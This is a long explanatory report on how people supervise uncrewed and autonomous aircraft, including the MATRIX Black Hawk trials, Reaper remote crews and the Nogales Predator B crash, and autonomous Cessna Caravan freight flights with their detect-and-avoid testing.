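On the first job, the sergeant was on a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron. He planned and ordered a delivery of Class I supplies (food and water) "from 70 nautical miles away" (130 kilometres). He chose the task and the destination, and the software flew the helicopter there. Lockheed Martin also writes in the release that he directed the payload "to a location 70 nautical miles away", so it is unclear whether he was that far from the helicopter at the start or from the place where it delivered the cargo. In the first case he might have watched the cargo arrive,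 but in the second he had only his tablet and perhaps a radio.

Once soldiers had unloaded that cargo, he had the helicopter fly long ovals over the lake for two parachute drops from different heights. He chose the pattern and the software kept the helicopter on it. Soldiers in the cabin released the loads, so people who could see the doorway, the parachute and the water below controlled the one irreversible step. Lockheed Martin describes the drops as "entirely under soldier control", which is accurate only if the phrase refers to several soldiers in different places.

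For the second job, the helicopter picked up a water trailer weighing 2,900 pounds (1,300 kilograms). The sergeant commanded the helicopter by tablet from the ground. He could order a hover at a chosen height, and the software held the helicopter there while soldiers underneath attached the trailer by hand. Lockheed Martin calls this an "autonomous hookup", although only the hovering was autonomous. Marines had done much the same under the K-MAX thirteen years earlier. The helicopter later made six more pickups this way, moving launch tubes for the HIMARS rocket launcher to another landing zone.

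Ramsey Bentley, a Sikorsky business development director, told The War Zone that ground crews said the helicopter was steadier than one with a human pilot. He gave no measurements, though recordings of the helicopter's position would easily settle the matter. He argued more convincingly that an operator standing to one side can see the helicopter, the load and the people together. On an ordinary sling pickup, the pilots can't see the hook, so a crew chief leans out and talks them into position.

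The third job was a simulated medical evacuation. The helicopter flew to an unprepared landing site and parked tail to tail with a piloted Black Hawk so that soldiers could move the patient across. This time the soldier giving the commands was inside the helicopter, so the flight is weak evidence for command from the ground. MATRIX flew the helicopter, but the published accounts don't specify whether the soldier or the software picked the exact landing spot. Lockheed Martin calls this soldier "untrained", which hardly fits the sergeant after his lesson, so it may have been someone else, though AUSA's *Soldier Flies Unmanned Black Hawk in Aviation First* treats them as the same person.

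### The pilot missing from the press release

The War Zone reports that every one of these flights had a safety pilot on board. It attributes this to the terms of the exercise, which took place in FAA-managed US airspace, where strict rules limit fully uncrewed flight. The Watch's *Pilot-optional UH-60 Black Hawk tested at U.S. military exercise* (2025) also reports a safety pilot and describes this as a legal requirement, but it draws on The War Zone's interview and may not be independent confirmation. A photograph from the exercise shows the safety pilot in the cockpit and another person in the cabin.

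Lockheed Martin's release doesn't mention the safety pilot, and coverage based on it could easily leave readers thinking there wasn't one. AVweb's *U.S. Soldier First to Command Autonomous Black Hawk* describes the helicopter performing its missions "without requiring onboard pilots". AUSA, the Army's professional association, called the aircraft unmanned in its headline. The Aviationist's *U.S. Soldier Takes Control of Autonomous Black Hawk During Northern Strike 25-2* (2025) was more careful, noting that it was unclear whether safety pilots were in the cockpit, although soldiers appeared to be on board.

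None of these accounts names the pilot in command. It was most likely the safety pilot, who was on board, qualified to fly a Black Hawk and able to take the controls. A sergeant with no pilot training probably could not have held that responsibility in civil airspace. If the safety pilot was in command, "soldier-controlled" fairly describes the tasking but not the whole flight, because the sergeant decided where the helicopter went and what it did there, while the safety pilot was responsible for its safety and could overrule him at any moment.

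The release also omits most of what a reader would need to judge the system. It doesn't give the number of flights or how often the safety pilot took over, apart from the remark that soldiers attached the water tank "without pilot intervention". It doesn't describe the wind, the visibility or any weather limits on flying. The public can't tell whether the sergeant entered a wrong point, the software rejected a landing site or an engineer had to help with the tablet. Such events would be normal in a week of trials, and describing them would have been more useful than listing more firsts.

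Airbus's competing aircraft, the MQ-72C, is a cargo version of the Lakota helicopter. It made five demonstration flights in Alabama with a safety pilot on board. An Airbus director said the pilot never needed to take over, according to TechRadar's *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters*. On one flight, the helicopter found its own way around a no-fly zone that appeared after takeoff. This is the manufacturer's own account of five flights, but it includes the number of takeovers, which Sikorsky could also publish for Northern Strike.

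### Commanding from further away

In October 2024, Stephanie Hill, a Lockheed Martin division president who is not a pilot, used a tablet at a conference in Washington to command the same Black Hawk, which was 300 miles (480 kilometres) away in Connecticut. She ordered it to take off, hover, fly a circuit and land, with safety pilots in the cockpit. The demonstration shows that a data link can carry such commands over that distance and that they are simple to give, but not what she could have done about a problem at the landing site, which she could not see for herself.

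Lockheed Martin claimed at the demonstration that MATRIX was "operationally tested" and would serve "any operator" in "any weather", but a circuit flown for a conference audience cannot support those claims. In March 2026 the Army was still preparing its own tests of how effectively people can control the system from the ground, according to Military Times' *US Army to demo first crew-free Black Hawk* (2026). At the comparable stage, the Navy's testers had already reported on the K-MAX.

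Near Earth Autonomy of Pittsburgh is converting older Black Hawks under a $15 million Army contract. Its version, the RUC-60, flew a series of tests at Tullahoma, Tennessee, on 19 November 2026. Drawing on the company's announcement, Ryan (2026) reports in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* that operators on the ground directed the helicopter beyond their line of sight and, from more than 45 nautical miles (83 kilometres) away, ordered it to hold. The helicopter took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet and checked unprepared landing sites for slopes and other hazards. It detected obstacles with a long-range laser scanner. Ryan does not mention whether a safety pilot was on board.

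An order to hold is about the simplest command a supervisor can give, and it is valuable because it keeps the mission from getting into more trouble while people on the ground work out what is happening. The K-MAX's operators could have used that time in June 2013, if they had known they needed it. The landing-site check replaces one that Marines in Afghanistan did by eye. A laser scanner may well find a hidden slope in the dark better than a tired Marine in night-vision goggles would. However, Ryan's list of what the helicopter evaluated does not include wind, which is what got the K-MAX into trouble.

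Near Earth eventually wants the RUC-60 to carry up to 8,000 pounds without a crew on board or continuous communication with the ground. FlightGlobal's *Near Earth Autonomy plans additional test flights of UH-60L autonomous demonstrator* quotes Lyle Chamberlain, the company's chief technology officer, as saying that autonomy "has to take on the full role of the crew", and gives talking to ground troops as an example. A pilot who hears gunfire over the radio will ask where it is coming from, and on an uncrewed flight the software or a supervisor has to do this instead.

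Sikorsky's U-Hawk, unveiled in 2025, is a Black Hawk with cargo doors and a ramp in place of the cockpit, which leaves no place for a safety pilot and adds 25% more cargo space (Lockheed Martin, 2025). A single operator with a tablet is supposed to command it from start-up to shutdown. In November 2025 company officials expected flight tests by the middle of 2026. On 8 October 2026, however, a Sikorsky manager said that the aircraft was in a hangar in Connecticut and promised a first flight later in the year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sikorsky's cockpitless U-Hawk enters flight test program*. A week later, Sikorsky's general manager said that it had "officially moved into a flight test program", according to Defense Daily's *Sikorsky’s Unmanned U-Hawk Enters Flight Test Program, Sees ‘More Interest’ From Marines*. Such a programme can begin with months of ground tests, so the announcement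 does not mean that the U-Hawk had flown, and no report of a first flight has followed.

The U-Hawk matters for supervision because it cannot carry a safety pilot. Sikorsky can first find most of the software's faults in its optionally piloted Black Hawk, with a pilot ready to take over. But the U-Hawk has a different nose and cheaper electronic flight controls, which the company will have to test with no one on board.

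### What a soldier can learn in an hour

"It really takes an operator, not a pilot," Bentley told The War Zone. He argued that the software now supplies skills that pilots spend years learning. One of the hardest is holding a helicopter still over a load that the pilot can't see, which he said takes years to learn. If the computer does this, the soldier only has to know what to ask for. This is plausible, because the Marines who guided the K-MAX never balanced it by hand either, and Sikorsky's earlier flights with novices also suggest that people learn its controls quickly.

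The sergeant learned the tablet interface in an hour, but supervising a flight also requires knowing which airspace the helicopter may enter and who else is using it. No account of Northern Strike mentions the sergeant talking to air traffic controllers or keeping the helicopter clear of other aircraft, and a qualified pilot on board could do both.

Weather is harder still to teach in an hour. A route drawn on a map doesn't show the wind, and a newcomer might not even know to ask for a wind report. Even the K-MAX's dedicated operators and the officers commanding its missions lost a helicopter to a tailwind. More training would not necessarily have saved it, because the operators never received the update they needed. A wind sensor at the landing zone, or software that automatically broke off the approach when the wind exceeded a limit, might have helped more than extra training.

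The K-MAX could lift 6,000 pounds at sea level but only 4,000 where the air was as thin as it normally is at 15,000 feet, according to FlightGlobal. A soldier who had watched it carry 5,000 pounds at a low base might hook up the same load in the mountains. Instead of relying on training to prevent this, the maker can install software that weighs the load and prevents takeoff if it is too heavy. The maker would have to show that the check works and that the operator can't skip it.

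That sort of substitution is hardest in an emergency. Lockheed Martin says MATRIX can carry out emergency procedures, and it may do so faster than a pilot would. But suppose one of the Black Hawk's two engines fails while the helicopter is flying over a village with a water trailer hanging beneath it. Dropping the trailer might save the helicopter but kill someone on the ground. Software could follow a rule set in advance, but if the operator has to choose, he must understand the choice within a few seconds, possibly from a boat 70 nautical miles away.

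We cannot tell from Northern Strike how the sergeant would have coped with any of this. He was one person, he flew for about a week, and the safety pilot could step in if he made a mistake. The exercise is reasonable evidence that a soldier with an hour's training can give tasks to a working helicopter while a qualified pilot looks after the flight, but nobody has shown that the soldier could supervise it alone.

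The arrangement in Afghanistan suggests that a soldier with little training could have a few powers at the landing site, such as marking the point, ordering the helicopter to wait or leave, and releasing the load. Someone with proper aviation training would remain responsible for the route, the weather and the rest of the flight. The soldier's hour of training would have to cover the wind and what to say on the radio when the helicopter starts to behave abnormally, because investigators found that people on the ground had failed at both in 2013.

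Bentley envisions future operations in which one non-pilot launches the helicopter and another takes command at the destination, and mentions no aviator at either end. The Army could test that proposal fairly cheaply. The test would need perhaps twenty soldiers instead of one, including some who had not used the tablet for a month, and a safety pilot ordered to stay silent unless the helicopter was in danger. The testers would change the wind, close some airspace mid-flight and simulate an engine failure with a load on the hook, then count how often the safety pilot had to take over.

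## The Reaper drone and its remote crews

The US Air Force has flown the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed surveillance drone, since 2006, and flew the smaller MQ-1 Predator for years before that. These two drones have provided far more experience of remote control than any uncrewed helicopter. Their pilots are trained aviators, unlike the sergeant at Northern Strike, and have steered the aircraft themselves for most of that time. The Reaper is therefore mainly a case of remote piloting, although software has recently begun to handle takeoff and landing while the crew supervises.

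### Two crews for one flight

A Reaper pilot flies the aircraft and fires its weapons from a ground control station, which is a cockpit in a building or a container. A sensor operator in the next seat aims the cameras. A mission intelligence coordinator passes information between them and the people who need the pictures. The crew sees the ground only through the aircraft's sensors, but it can draw on far more intelligence than a fighter pilot can. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who commanded Reaper units, said the crew has "unlimited bandwidth" for this intelligence (Nieberg, 2026, *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*).

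Until recently every flight also needed a second crew near the runway. According to Air Force Reserve Command, this launch and recovery crew flies the aircraft by C-band radio, which needs a clear line of sight between the ground antenna and the aircraft. After takeoff the crew switches on the aircraft's Ku-band satellite terminal and hands over control to the mission crew, who may be on another continent. At the end of the mission the launch and recovery crew takes back control and lands the aircraft. Cantwell said launch crews used to deploy around the world without flying the missions.

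At each handover, both crews have to know who is in control, and the receiving station's controls have to match the aircraft's current settings. Otherwise, a throttle in the wrong position in Nevada could change the power of an aircraft's engine in the Middle East as soon as control passed.

### From the stick to the aircraft and back

When the pilot moves the stick, the station turns the movement into data and encrypts it. A cable may then carry the data to a ground terminal that can reach the right satellite. The satellite relays the command to the aircraft, where a computer moves the control surfaces. The aircraft's camera and instruments record the result, which returns to the pilot's screen by the same route.

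Distance alone delays control of a Reaper by satellite. A communications satellite that stays above one point on the equator orbits at about 35,800 kilometres, so a command travels at least 71,600 kilometres up to the satellite and down to the aircraft. That takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light, and the video takes just as long to return, so the pilot sees the effect of a control movement almost half a second later at best. Encryption, video compression and ground cables add to the delay. In *SLR*, an Air Force article from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, Munguia says crews made manual landings over a line-of-sight link because of the delay, but does not say how long it was.

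A half-second delay hardly matters in a slow turn at 20,000 feet, but on final approach at 100 knots the aircraft covers about 25 metres in that time. If a gust pushes the nose down, the pilot sees it late and pulls back, then pulls harder because the first correction has not yet appeared on the screen. The nose rises too far, and the pilot pushes forward just as late. Each correction can make the next error worse while the aircraft is close to the ground.

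Automatic landing avoids this problem because the computer making the corrections is on board and gets its measurements without delay. The distant crew can start, taxi, launch and land the Reaper by satellite link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force conducts first of its kind combat refuel of CENTCOM drone* describes how a crew in Florida landed a Reaper in Southwest Asia, where a transport aircraft refuelled it, and then sent it back into combat. The Air Force no longer needs a launch crew and its equipment at every base, and the Reaper can divert to more airfields.

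Munguia writes that crews can still "intervene immediately" if something looks unsafe, but their commands cross the same satellite link. A crew can therefore reasonably order the aircraft to abandon an approach a kilometre from the runway, but can't correct a bad touchdown. When Munguia wrote, most Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft. They will supervise a manoeuvre they have not learned to fly by hand, which makes it harder for them to recognise when a landing is starting to go wrong.

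### When the link fails

The Predator B, the manufacturer General Atomics' name for the Reaper, followed a set procedure when it lost its link in 2006. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes the procedure in detail. Before each mission, the crew uploaded a route, a first heading and an altitude. The procedure began when the aircraft stopped receiving commands. Designers have to choose how long the aircraft should go without commands before it treats the link as lost, because a momentary dropout should not trigger the procedure, but a long wait leaves no one in control of the aircraft.

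The aircraft then turned to the preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds, unless it was already near or above the preset altitude. Next it flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres) away. Once it had reached both that point and the preset altitude, or after 30 minutes at most, it began to fly the rest of the stored route, which formed a loop. The crew kept trying to reconnect. The aircraft could not land by itself, so if they failed, it flew the loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) called for a final step that would take the aircraft to a safe place to crash.

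Every step assumes that the fault is temporary or that the aircraft can fly away from it. An enemy who jams the link by transmitting noise on its frequencies can make both assumptions false. Short bursts of jamming could make the aircraft switch repeatedly between its crew's control and its stored route. A jammer that kept transmitting would outlast the 30 minutes, and climbing might only give the jammer a clearer line to the aircraft's antenna. If the enemy also jammed satellite navigation, the aircraft might be unable to follow the route or find the safe place at its end. An aircraft that can land itself has a better last resort, but it needs a way to locate the runway and to check that its own side still holds it.

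A stored route can also fail because it is out of date. A contractor drew up the Predator B's routes using satellite pictures from a website, some of them one to three years old, and the border agency that owned the aircraft checked the routes on the same website. Neither used any other method to confirm that the routes avoided houses. The agency also changed its routes without telling air traffic controllers, who could then expect the aircraft in the wrong place.

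The altitude setting could become outdated during a single flight. On the night of the Nogales accident, a pilot had set it to 9,000 feet for the area around the airfield, and nobody increased it when the aircraft moved on to its patrol at 15,000 feet. Even with a working engine, the aircraft would have skipped the climb and headed for a point 6,000 feet below, leaving its reserved airspace and becoming harder for the ground antenna to reach.

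### The crash near Nogales

US Customs and Border Protection used the Predator B to watch the border with Mexico at night. General Atomics supplied the pilots, who flew it over a line-of-sight link from a control station at an Army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera.

Each console had a lever whose function depended on who was using it. For the pilot, the forward position let fuel into the engine and the middle position shut it off. For the camera operator, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the iris. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could take control from the other console, and its lever would immediately start to control the fuel. A checklist required the pilot to match the positions of the two levers before switching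 and to have pilots in both seats.

The consoles had frozen 16 times in the four and a half months before the accident. On 24 April 2006 a freeze delayed takeoff by almost two hours. A technician swapped processor cards between the two consoles on the advice of the company's support staff, and the problem seemed to go away.

The fault came back after 3 a.m., when the pilot's screen froze. The agent left the camera console and the pilot took his place, in a "hurry" and without the checklist. Control passed at 03:32:57 with the lever in the middle, and an engine warning appeared four seconds later. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The console's main screen did not show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. A lower screen listed the warning among several others, which were not sorted by urgency. An alarm also sounded, but the station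 used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant a lost satellite link.

The crew concluded that the second console had frozen too, although recorded data later showed that it was working. They switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link climb. This made sense for a healthy aircraft with a broken console, but this aircraft was without fuel. All data from the aircraft stopped at 03:35:03, a little over two minutes after the transfer. The NTSB found that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly. He could no longer do so once the link was gone and the aircraft had glided below the antenna's line of sight.

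The backups failed because they depended on the engine. Running on battery power, the aircraft shut down its satellite link, which was the backup for the line-of-sight radio. The automatic ignition could not work without that link. The aircraft also shut down its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to controllers. The pilot told controllers that he had lost the link, but not that the aircraft was sinking out of its reserved airspace, and nobody declared an emergency. At about 03:50 the aircraft hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

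The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator, whose console had no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. The agency had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp. The NTSB also blamed the unresolved freezes, the manufacturer's maintenance and the agency's weak oversight.

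The probable cause omits the lever's double function, which deserves at least as much blame. The danger had come to light in July 2004, almost two years before Nogales, when the crew of a very similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard also cut off the fuel by switching positions. That crew restarted the engine. People under pressure sometimes skip checklists, and a lock that blocks the transfer until the levers match would catch the mistake. The NTSB learned of a proposal for such a lock after the crash, but in October 2007 it was still waiting for the details it needed to judge whether the lock worked.

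### Missing noises and vibrations

The Nogales crew had to read on a screen that the engine had stopped, whereas a pilot on board would almost certainly have heard it stop and felt the aircraft slow down. Remote crews, like the supervisors of an empty Black Hawk, also cannot feel vibrations or turbulence, or smell anything on the aircraft.

Researchers have tried to replace some of these sensations. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 students and research staff watch over a simulated drone while up to three others flew at it. The participants had camera views on screens, a vest that vibrated to show where each drone was coming from, or both. Their average rating of their own situational awareness was 16.0 with the screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without the screens.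 Workload ratings did not differ significantly among the three conditions.

The vest indicated where the danger was, whereas people with only screens had to find it themselves, so the gain may come from better information rather than from touch. None of the participants was a Reaper pilot, and how aware people feel is a poor guide to how quickly they would notice an engine failure. The result is still a reason to test vibration for engine warnings, since the Nogales crew already had more visual warnings than they could sort through.

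### What counts as a crash rate

Around 2008, some counts put the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft at 100 times that of crewed ones. Such a comparison means little unless the reader knows what the accidents were divided by, such as flights or flight hours. The Nogales aircraft crashed on its 118th flight, after 1,217 hours in the air. Military accident rates are usually given per 100,000 flight hours, and one loss in 1,217 hours works out to 82 on that scale, but a single crash of a single aircraft is far too little data to give a rate for the whole fleet.

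It also matters whether accidents are counted per hour or per flight, because takeoff and landing are risky and a Reaper does them rarely. In 20 hours of flying it may land once, while a fighter on two-hour sorties lands ten times. Counting per hour therefore makes the Reaper look safer by comparison, while counting per flight makes it look less safe. A fair comparison would give both figures and compare aircraft on similar missions.

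The military does not treat a shoot-down as an accident, so combat losses need a separate count. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028* reports that the fleet shrank from 182 aircraft in October 2025 to about 135 by June 2026, after heavy losses in the war with Iran. Better consoles would not have saved most of the lost aircraft, but the same losses in a crewed fleet would have put dozens of crews at risk of death or capture.

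### One pilot for several aircraft

Putting the pilot on the ground does not reduce the number of pilots needed, so the Air Force has repeatedly tried to have each pilot control more aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes tests in which one pilot controlled four Predators and could attack a target with one while the other three stayed nearby on standby. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the system became operational in March 2006 and that crews used it over Iraq.

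Each Predator still had its own sensor operator, which limited the savings. Four aircraft needed five people instead of the usual four pilots and four sensor operators. The arrangement also worked only while no more than one aircraft needed the pilot's full attention. If a second one lost its link, or its sensor operator found a target, during an attack, the pilot would have had to neglect one of the two aircraft.

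In May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff still wanted pilots to fly more than one aircraft at a time. Each Predator normally had its own crew, according to SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009). A General Atomics director later told Janes that the Air Force had not adopted the company's earlier multi-aircraft system. That seems to contradict the 2006 account, but both can be true if the Air Force used the system for a while without making it standard.

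By then the company was promoting a replacement intended only for transit flights and routine surveillance. According to UAS Vision, the company demonstrated the new system with one pilot and two of its own Reapers. The narrower purpose is sensible because an aircraft cruising to its patrol area rarely needs pilot input.

In a more ambitious trial on 6 December 2023, an ordinary crew of one pilot and one sensor operator controlled three Reapers (Roza, 2024, *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict*). This arrangement needed fewer sensor operators as well as fewer pilots, but one person can hardly study three camera pictures at once, so the trial does not show that one crew can do the work of three.

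### Staffing a fleet that flies around the clock

Each Reaper patrol, which the Air Force calls a combat line, runs day and night. Just over four crews, each working five eight-hour shifts, could cover the 168 hours in a week, but that leaves nobody to cover leave, illness or training. In a leaked memo from about 2015, the head of the Air Force's combat command wanted ten crews per line and set 8.5 as the emergency level, but the command had fewer than eight. The Verge Today's *Air force drone fleet breaking point pilot shortage* reports that the Air Force took operators out of its schools to fill the gap. This left the schools short of staff and made it harder to train new crews.

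Remote crews can go home when their shift ends, and a fresh pilot can take over halfway through a flight. They still work at night and spend hours watching little happen, much like the lone airline pilots in Europe's simulator study who were bored and exhausted. The Nogales pilot was on duty from 7 p.m. to 5 a.m. He had flown for two hours in the evening and had been back at the controls for about half an hour when he switched consoles. The NTSB did not name fatigue as a cause, but he had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault at about 3:30 a.m., when fatigue can make that harder.

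Losing aircraft has not reduced the number of crews needed. An Air Force general told senators in May 2026 that the fleet could still sustain 56 combat lines, according to Military Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). At the memo's preferred ratio, that would take 560 crews. Automatic takeoff and landing helps by freeing the people who used to deploy as launch crews. In March 2026, the Air Force reactivated a Reaper squadron in Nevada that will work this way.

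The control stations also need maintenance crews. DVIDS's *25th ACMS Shifts to 24/7 Combat Support* (2026) describes a maintenance squadron of about 120 people that had looked after training stations and now supports combat flights around the clock. To get enough stations, it rebuilt old mobile ones, some from long-term storage. It was so short of qualified inspectors that commanders allowed more junior airmen to certify the cockpits as safe. General Atomics is adapting the existing stations to fly both the Reaper and its newer MQ-9B, and expects to begin flight tests by the end of 2026, according to its *GA-ASI Adapts Ground Control Station to Fly MQ-9B* (2026).

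The Air Force plans to replace the Reaper with a cheaper, semi-autonomous drone called the Massed Modular Aircraft. *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (Novelly, 2026) gives a target price of $10 million before sensors and other systems. The Air Force wants 500 aircraft by 2032, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force targets MMA Reaper successor prototypes in 2028*. At the Reaper's current ratio of aircraft to combat lines, 500 aircraft could sustain about 200 lines, which would take some 2,000 crews at ten per line.

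The Air Force is unlikely to find that many, so each person will have to supervise several aircraft that mostly fly themselves. Colonel Brandon Baker, who ran planning for remotely piloted aircraft, expected this while the Predator was still in service. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots would have to move from flying one aircraft to being "on the loop" for a fleet of small ones, and that a human would still decide on each airstrike.

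## Civil aircraft flown from a remote operations centre

Two Californian companies, Reliable Robotics and Joby Aviation, have each converted a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane common in regional freight. A pilot in a distant centre can supervise each aircraft from gate to gate. Both companies call this person a remote pilot, but the job is supervision, because software steers the aircraft. Unlike most Reapers, the Caravans use ordinary civil airports, where other pilots look for traffic by eye and controllers expect radio replies.

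### From gate to gate

Joby Aviation acquired its autonomous flight system in 2024 when it bought the autonomy division of Xwing, another start-up. The company's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) describes a pilot in command on the ground who watches the flight, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control.

On a flight to deliver engine parts, for example, the Caravan's remote pilot checks the plan and asks the controller for permission to taxi. The software steers the aircraft to the runway, takes off once the pilot has clearance, follows the route, lands and taxis to its parking place. The aircraft can land at unfamiliar airfields using onboard sensors and imagery, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*.

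Air traffic controllers give instructions to a person, so someone has to turn each one into a change to the aircraft's flight plan. This is easy for a new altitude but harder for "Follow the Cessna ahead of you." A pilot on board would look for the Cessna and report it in sight, but a remote pilot has to find it on a screen or tell the controller that they can't.

The remote pilot's voice travels by data link to the Caravan, which transmits it over its standard radios. Controllers therefore need no new equipment, and nearby pilots hear both sides of the conversation. However, a broken link can cut off the pilot's voice along with the commands. The centre then needs another way to reach the controller, such as a telephone, and the controller needs to know in advance what the aircraft will do.

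### Long flights, and one short flight with nobody on board

Only one of the two companies' best-known flights definitely had an empty cockpit. In that flight, in November 2023, Reliable's Caravan took off from Hollister, California, flew a pattern and landed. The flight took about 12 minutes including taxiing, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot*. The remote pilot, Danah Tommalieh, was 50 miles (80 kilometres) away, and a team of observers on the ground supported her.

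Joby has flown much further, but with a safety pilot. In a 2024 Air Force exercise, its Caravan covered more than 3,900 miles (6,300 kilometres) between nine locations, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Demonstrates Autonomous Flight in United States Air Force ‘Agile Flag’ Exercise*. A year later it flew more than 7,000 miles around Hawaii in over 40 hours, supervised mainly from Guam, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025). The Air Force laboratory confirms the ground station in Guam and the safety pilot on each flight, but its innovation arm awarded the contracts for the trials, so it is not a disinterested source.

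In September 2026 the Caravan flew 3,199 miles (5,148 kilometres) across the United States in stages. Remote pilots supervised it from California and South Carolina, up to 2,323 miles away. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) reports that the safety pilot made no control inputs, even when the aircraft diverted around thunderstorms.

That figure is more useful than what Sikorsky has given for its Black Hawk, but it covers only inputs to the controls. It would not include a safety pilot looking out for traffic, noticing a strange noise or warning the remote pilot over the intercom. Joby has not published a count of takeovers for its whole record of more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours.

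New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* reports that FAA rules required the safety pilot, and that the aircraft flew under an experimental certificate for research and development. Joby says a monitoring pilot is on board for "select operations", which somewhat understates how often one is present, since one was on board for the crossing and both of these exercises.

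Reliable's latest flights are harder to assess. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that its Caravan flew in October 2026 at Albuquerque International Sunport, in controlled airspace that military and civilian traffic share. AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* notes that the FAA announced the flight without specifying how long it lasted or whether a safety pilot was on board. A flight with an empty cockpit at a working airport would have had a precedent, since *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* (Popa, 2026) reports that another company, Elroy Air, flew an uncrewed cargo aircraft from a controlled airport under the same federal programme. Elroy's aircraft is in the 500-pound cargo class, much smaller than a Caravan.

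### Finding traffic without a pilot's eyes

Pilots are expected to see and avoid other aircraft. A remote pilot cannot look out of the window, so the Caravan needs a detect-and-avoid system that finds other aircraft and calculates how to avoid them.

Other aircraft are easiest to find when they broadcast their own position, which many do through a system called ADS-B Out. Some only have a transponder that replies to a radio signal. The time the reply takes gives the distance, and the reply can include the altitude, but an antenna that receives equally from all directions cannot measure the direction of the reply. Some aircraft have neither system, so radar has to detect the radio waves they reflect.

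In a final report to the FAA in September 2025, Reliable Robotics described how its system combines these sources. Ground radars track traffic around the airport, and a radio sends the tracks to the Caravan. An onboard computer merges them with data from the aircraft's own receivers. ACAS X, collision-avoidance software developed by the FAA, then produces alerts and suggested manoeuvres, which appear on the remote pilot's display.

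Reliable tested a prototype at Hollister over eight days. Its engineers staged 56 encounters with a Cessna 182 or a small drone, and in 52 of them the aircraft came as close as planned. For the drone encounters, the engineers altered the recorded heights to simulate a conflict, because regulations required the real aircraft to stay further apart.

The system suggested an appropriate way to stay safely separated in only 67.7% of the encounters the engineers considered. Its guidance came too late in 25.8% of those that needed intervention. These percentages match 21 and 8 out of 31 encounters, so they are rough estimates, but they are still far from what a pilot would want.

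Reliable suspected that the transponder tracks were at fault. In most encounters they were wrong by thousands of feet in distance and hundreds of feet in altitude. In many encounters the system had no track that matched the other aircraft, or had one only briefly. The ground radars measured distance and direction well but generally did not meet their target for elevation accuracy, and they sometimes lost track of an aircraft for no clear reason. The data link was fast enough but had more gaps than Reliable's target allowed.

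Reliable staged difficult encounters and tested a prototype, so its results do not give the collision risk on an ordinary flight. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that ACAS X behaved differently near the airport than en route. "Completes" is a poor summary of the tests, because a reader of the headline could easily assume that the system had passed. Reliable deserves some credit for including the poor results in its report.

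Reliable Robotics has also described the division of work between pilot and system in two ways. In its April 2026 release, carried in RoboticsTomorrow as *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect and Avoid Testing for the FAA* (2026), the company said the remote pilot is responsible, with the system's help, for both keeping a good distance from other aircraft and avoiding collisions. A month earlier, it had announced that the system "autonomously mitigates traffic conflicts". If the pilot has to approve each avoiding turn, a link failure during a conflict removes the protection. An aircraft that turns by itself could react to a false track and fly towards traffic that the system has missed.

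Better sensors would help with either design. NASA has worked with Reliable on using surveillance radar data to detect traffic. Where existing radar coverage reaches low enough, small airports could avoid the cost of their own radars.

### What the certificate would cover

Reliable Robotics is seeking FAA approval for an autopilot that stays on from taxi to landing. The FAA accepted the company's certification plan in June 2023, and the plan needed no special conditions or exemptions, according to AviationPros' *Reliable Robotics Flies Large Cargo Aircraft With No One on Board*. However, the approval it seeks is for a Caravan with a pilot on board. Automated Warehouse's *Reliable Robotics achieves major FAA milestone* describes a single pilot who is there for unexpected procedures.

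In its September 2025 report, Reliable wrote that it had not applied for a certification project for uncrewed flight, partly because nobody had validated several key technologies, including detect-and-avoid. As of late 2026, neither company appears to have obtained FAA certification for an uncrewed Caravan.

The armed forces can approve their own flights. FLYING Magazine's *Reliable Robotics Earns Military Airworthiness for Remotely Piloted Caravan* reports that the company received military airworthiness approval. Goldstein's *Reliable Robotics Signs Purchase Agreement With Air Force* reports that it agreed to sell the Air Force a system for tests on an uncrewed Caravan from mid-2026. The military approval does not authorise a commercial freight service. For civil flights, the company is relying on the federal test programme, under which its own small airline plans to carry cargo from Albuquerque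 to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

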